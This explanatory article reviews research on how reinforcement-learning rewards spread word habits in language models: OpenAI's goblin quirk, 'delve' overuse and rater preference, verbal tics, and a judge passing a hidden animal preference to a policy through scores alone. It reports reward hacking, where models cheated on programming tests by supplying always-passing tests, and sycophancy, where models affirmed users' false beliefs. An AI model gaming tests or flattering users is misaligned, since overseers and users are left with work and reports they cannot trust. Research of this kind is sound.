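Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default manner that influences its behaviour under every prompt. They suggest that when the training prompt is close to this default, as a generic prompt is, training changes the default and the habit spreads. They measured closeness by comparing the model's internal activity under each prompt with its activity under no system prompt. Across 15 prompts and four habits, habits tended to stay more confined to the training prompt when that prompt was further from the default (average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B).

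One of the 15 prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. After training with it, goblins were 61.9 percentage points more common under that prompt than under others, so the habit stayed mostly within that prompt. This may be compatible with OpenAI's finding because the two measures differ. Even a rate of 0.4% under other prompts could be a large relative increase for a word that a model almost never used before.

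Earlier training may also matter. ChatGPT had been mentioning goblins more often since GPT-5.1, so they may already have been part of the model's default style when later Nerdy training began, as in the last row of the table. The experiment can't confirm this explanation for ChatGPT because the experiment's models learned from examples that all contained a goblin, which is a much stronger signal than a reward that tends to favour the word.

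### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality.

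OpenAI employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so the company added an instruction against it. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the instruction appeared in a file OpenAI had posted on GitHub. It barred mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* suggests that the public attention led OpenAI to publish its explanation. The company also gave users a command that starts Codex without the instruction.

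An instruction can suppress the word immediately, but the model keeps the underlying tendency. Changing the reward and the data addresses the cause, but helps only models trained on the corrected versions.

Zhao and colleagues tried to prevent the spread during training by adding a KL penalty on answers the model gives without a system prompt. The usual KL penalty applies to the prompts in the training task and doesn't directly constrain the model in other settings. When they trained Qwen3-4B under the helpful-assistant prompt with the extra penalty, goblins appeared in 61.0% of responses under that prompt and only 4.5% under other prompts. Mixing in the original model's ordinary answers worked about as well, with rates of 62.7% and 4.0%.

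They also used the penalty in reinforcement learning on programming problems, where a policy could earn full marks by supplying a test that always passed. The penalty cut this cheating from between 42% and 55% of responses, depending on the prompt, to at most 0.2%, and preserved the gains in accuracy. But cheating also disappeared under the training prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty would let a developer reward a playful personality under one prompt and confine it to that prompt.

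### "Delve" and the people who rate text

A model may overuse a word because it was rewarded for a personality, or because the preference model used to train it learned from human raters to favor that word.

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, looked for words that had become more common in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 without an obvious reason, and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than human authors did when writing abstracts. They found 21, including "delves", "underscores" and "surpasses". These words were much rarer in Wikipedia, news and other collections the researchers checked, so ChatGPT probably did not simply copy their frequency from its training text.

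They then gave human abstracts and ChatGPT's versions to two Llama 2 models. The Base model had learned only to predict text, while the Chat model had also gone through fine-tuning and training on human feedback. The table shows how unexpected the text was for each model, with lower values for more expected text.

| | Llama 2 Base | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Human abstracts | 1.616 | 1.051 |
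| ChatGPT's abstracts | 1.633 | 0.886 |

ChatGPT's writing was clearly more predictable than human writing only when measured with the Chat model. This fits the idea that later training favours such prose, but the result can't separate the effect of human feedback from that of fine-tuning, or the effect of the 21 words from that of other features of the text.

In a direct but inconclusive test, Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the words. Participants slightly preferred abstracts without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. They were less likely to choose abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they associated the word with AI. The researchers had also told ChatGPT to use particular words, which may have made some abstracts worse.

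Juzek and Ward's next study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), compared continuations of about 9,850 abstracts by Llama 3.2 Base and Llama 3.2 Instruct. "Nuanced" occurred 0.6 times per million words in the Base model's text and 51.4 times in the Instruct model's. They then had the Instruct model write many versions of the same abstracts and picked 30 pairs of versions of similar length, one with many of the words the Instruct model favoured and one with few. This time the model did not have to use any particular word, and they removed versions with well-known AI words such as "delve".

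The researchers recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where companies often hire raters, and kept 4,039 ratings after excluding careless participants. The raters chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time. When that version contained "nuanced", they chose it only 46.6% of the time.

A preference this slight can still have a large effect. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 52.4% chance of winning corresponds to a score difference of about 0.096. With a KL penalty of β = 0.04, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the favoured version by exp(0.096/0.04), or about 11. A real run may not reach that optimum, and the calculation assumes that the preference model learns the raters' preference exactly.

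The result doesn't prove that the words caused the preference, since versions with more of them may also have differed in sentence structure or tone. Llama Instruct also differs from Llama Base in more than preference training. The two studies make it plausible that human feedback contributes to word overuse, but they don't show that it is the main cause.

### When a repeated word is a tic

A word can become more frequent without being out of place. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of current models, defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression or pattern that is only weakly connected to what the text needs to communicate. Tics can be single words, routine praise, stock reassurance or the same contrast in every other paragraph.

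Wu and colleagues propose measuring both how many responses contain a pattern and how many contain it unnecessarily. If "goblin" appears in 12 of 1,000 responses, and 4 of those are about folklore or games, then 1.2% of responses contain the word and 0.8% contain it unnecessarily. Banning the word might bring both rates to zero, but the model could start mentioning another creature unnecessarily instead.

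The review covers evidence up to 1 October 2026 and includes few comparable measurements of the newest models. One user complained that GPT-6 Astra's wording was dense, and a second said that it repeated explanations in one task but wrote precise fiction in another. Such reports can help researchers decide what to measure, but they can't show how common a habit is.

### A preference that travels through scores

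In the goblin case, the reward favoured a word that was visible in the text. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a judge could pass on a preference that the scored text never mentions. Earlier research had shown that a model could pick up another model's traits by training on number sequences the other model had written. In this experiment, the policy trained only on its own text, and the judge supplied only scores.

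The policies were two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. The judge was a copy of the policy's own starting model that had been given a favourite animal, either by fine-tuning or by a system prompt, such as one declaring a love of elephants. Each policy wrote lists of invented words or numbers, under rules that excluded the names of the favourite animals. Each policy was trained with GRPO for 80 steps, and the reward was the log probability that the judge assigned to the list.

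Training can change a policy's preferences for reasons unrelated to the judge's favourite. Kim and Choi therefore trained a second policy from the same starting point, with a judge that preferred another animal, such as the tiger. Let B be the logarithm of the probability of "elephant" minus that of "tiger", averaged over 40 questions about preferences. The effect is

S = ½ × (change in B with the elephant judge − change in B with the tiger judge)

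They tried 48 combinations of model, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals, and excluded two because the starting model broke the rules too often. In 17 of the remaining 46, the policy moved towards its judge's favourite animal, at a false-discovery rate of 5%, which means that about one in 20 such findings should be a false alarm. Six of the 17 used only numbers.

The effect was small. In a typical case, S was 0.035, so the ratio of the two animals' probabilities differed between the policies by a factor of exp(0.07), or about 1.07. If one policy assigned the animals equal probabilities, the other would assign them about 52% and 48%.

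### Removing the judge's preference from the reward

To test whether the scores caused the change, Kim and Choi had both judges score every list. They split the reward into the part that the judges shared and the part that differed between them:

reward = c + α × s

Here c is the mean of the two judges' scores, and s is half the difference between the score from the policy's own judge and the score from the other judge. If the elephant judge gives a list −20 and the tiger judge gives it −22, c is −21. For the policy with the elephant judge, s is +1. Setting α to 1 restores that policy's original reward of −20, while setting it to 0 gives both policies the same reward, −21.

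Kim and Choi ran this test on two combinations, both with sloths and lemurs. Setting α to 0 lowered S by 0.107 in one and by 0.084 in the other, which removed the effect. These reductions changed the ratio between the animals' probabilities by factors of about 1.24 and 1.18. The policies still learned to write valid lists and moved about as far from their starting points as before. The part of the reward that carried the preference accounted for only a few per cent of the reward's variance.

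The preference slightly affected the scores. Judges of invented words favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name. When judges scored number lists, naming an animal in their prompt shifted their preference for large or small numbers. Whether this affected the policy depended on how the policy internally linked those strings or numbers to animal names. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family or was a larger model.

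They also tested judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, in 12 combinations. By the end of training, four policies had moved towards their judge's trait and two had moved away from it. In the Qwen model, rudeness and harshness also affected the estimated probabilities of its answers about itself, but the choices implied by those probabilities shifted by at most one percentage point.

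The policies' answers rarely changed in the animal experiments. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 combinations and found a shift in two, but the evidence was weak once they accounted for the number of tests. The reward also differs from most rubric scores because it measures how probable the judge finds a text. A judge that rounds its verdict to a score out of ten might pass on less of its preference, or none. The risk is probably greatest when a developer uses a copy of the policy as the judge and takes the reward directly from the copy's probabilities.

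### A harmless quirk or a wider problem?

OpenAI describes the goblins as a quirk that some people find delightful and others annoying, and as an example of how rewards can shape behaviour in unexpected ways. Some commentators treat them as a small instance of a general alignment problem. A narrow reward favoured a superficial feature, which then appeared where the reward had never applied. This did not require the model to plan or understand anything.

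There is fairly strong evidence that harmful habits can spread in the same way. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to cheat on programming tests under the helpful-assistant prompt. Qwen3-4B then cheated on 69.0% of test problems under that prompt and 69.5% under other prompts, so cheating spread even more completely than the goblin habit. Training for a tone can also affect accuracy. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which models fine-tuned to sound warmer had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the original models and affirmed users' false beliefs more often.

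But these results don't make the goblin metaphors themselves dangerous. A misplaced metaphor does the reader little harm, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model had acquired a goal or that the habit led to worse behaviour. Spread can even be useful, as OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that reinforcement learning on beneficial traits improved models' alignment more broadly.

It is also reasonable to call the habit fixable, since OpenAI found a cause and could remove the reward and filter the data. But the repair came too late for GPT-5.5, even though staff had measured the first increase months earlier. "Goblin" was also unusually easy to investigate because a program can search for the word in millions of responses, while excessive agreement has no such marker. Wu and colleagues recall that OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it made the model too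 validating, a problem the company's standard evaluations had missed. A developer can still compare such behaviour with and without the training prompt, but only after someone suspects it and finds a way to score it.
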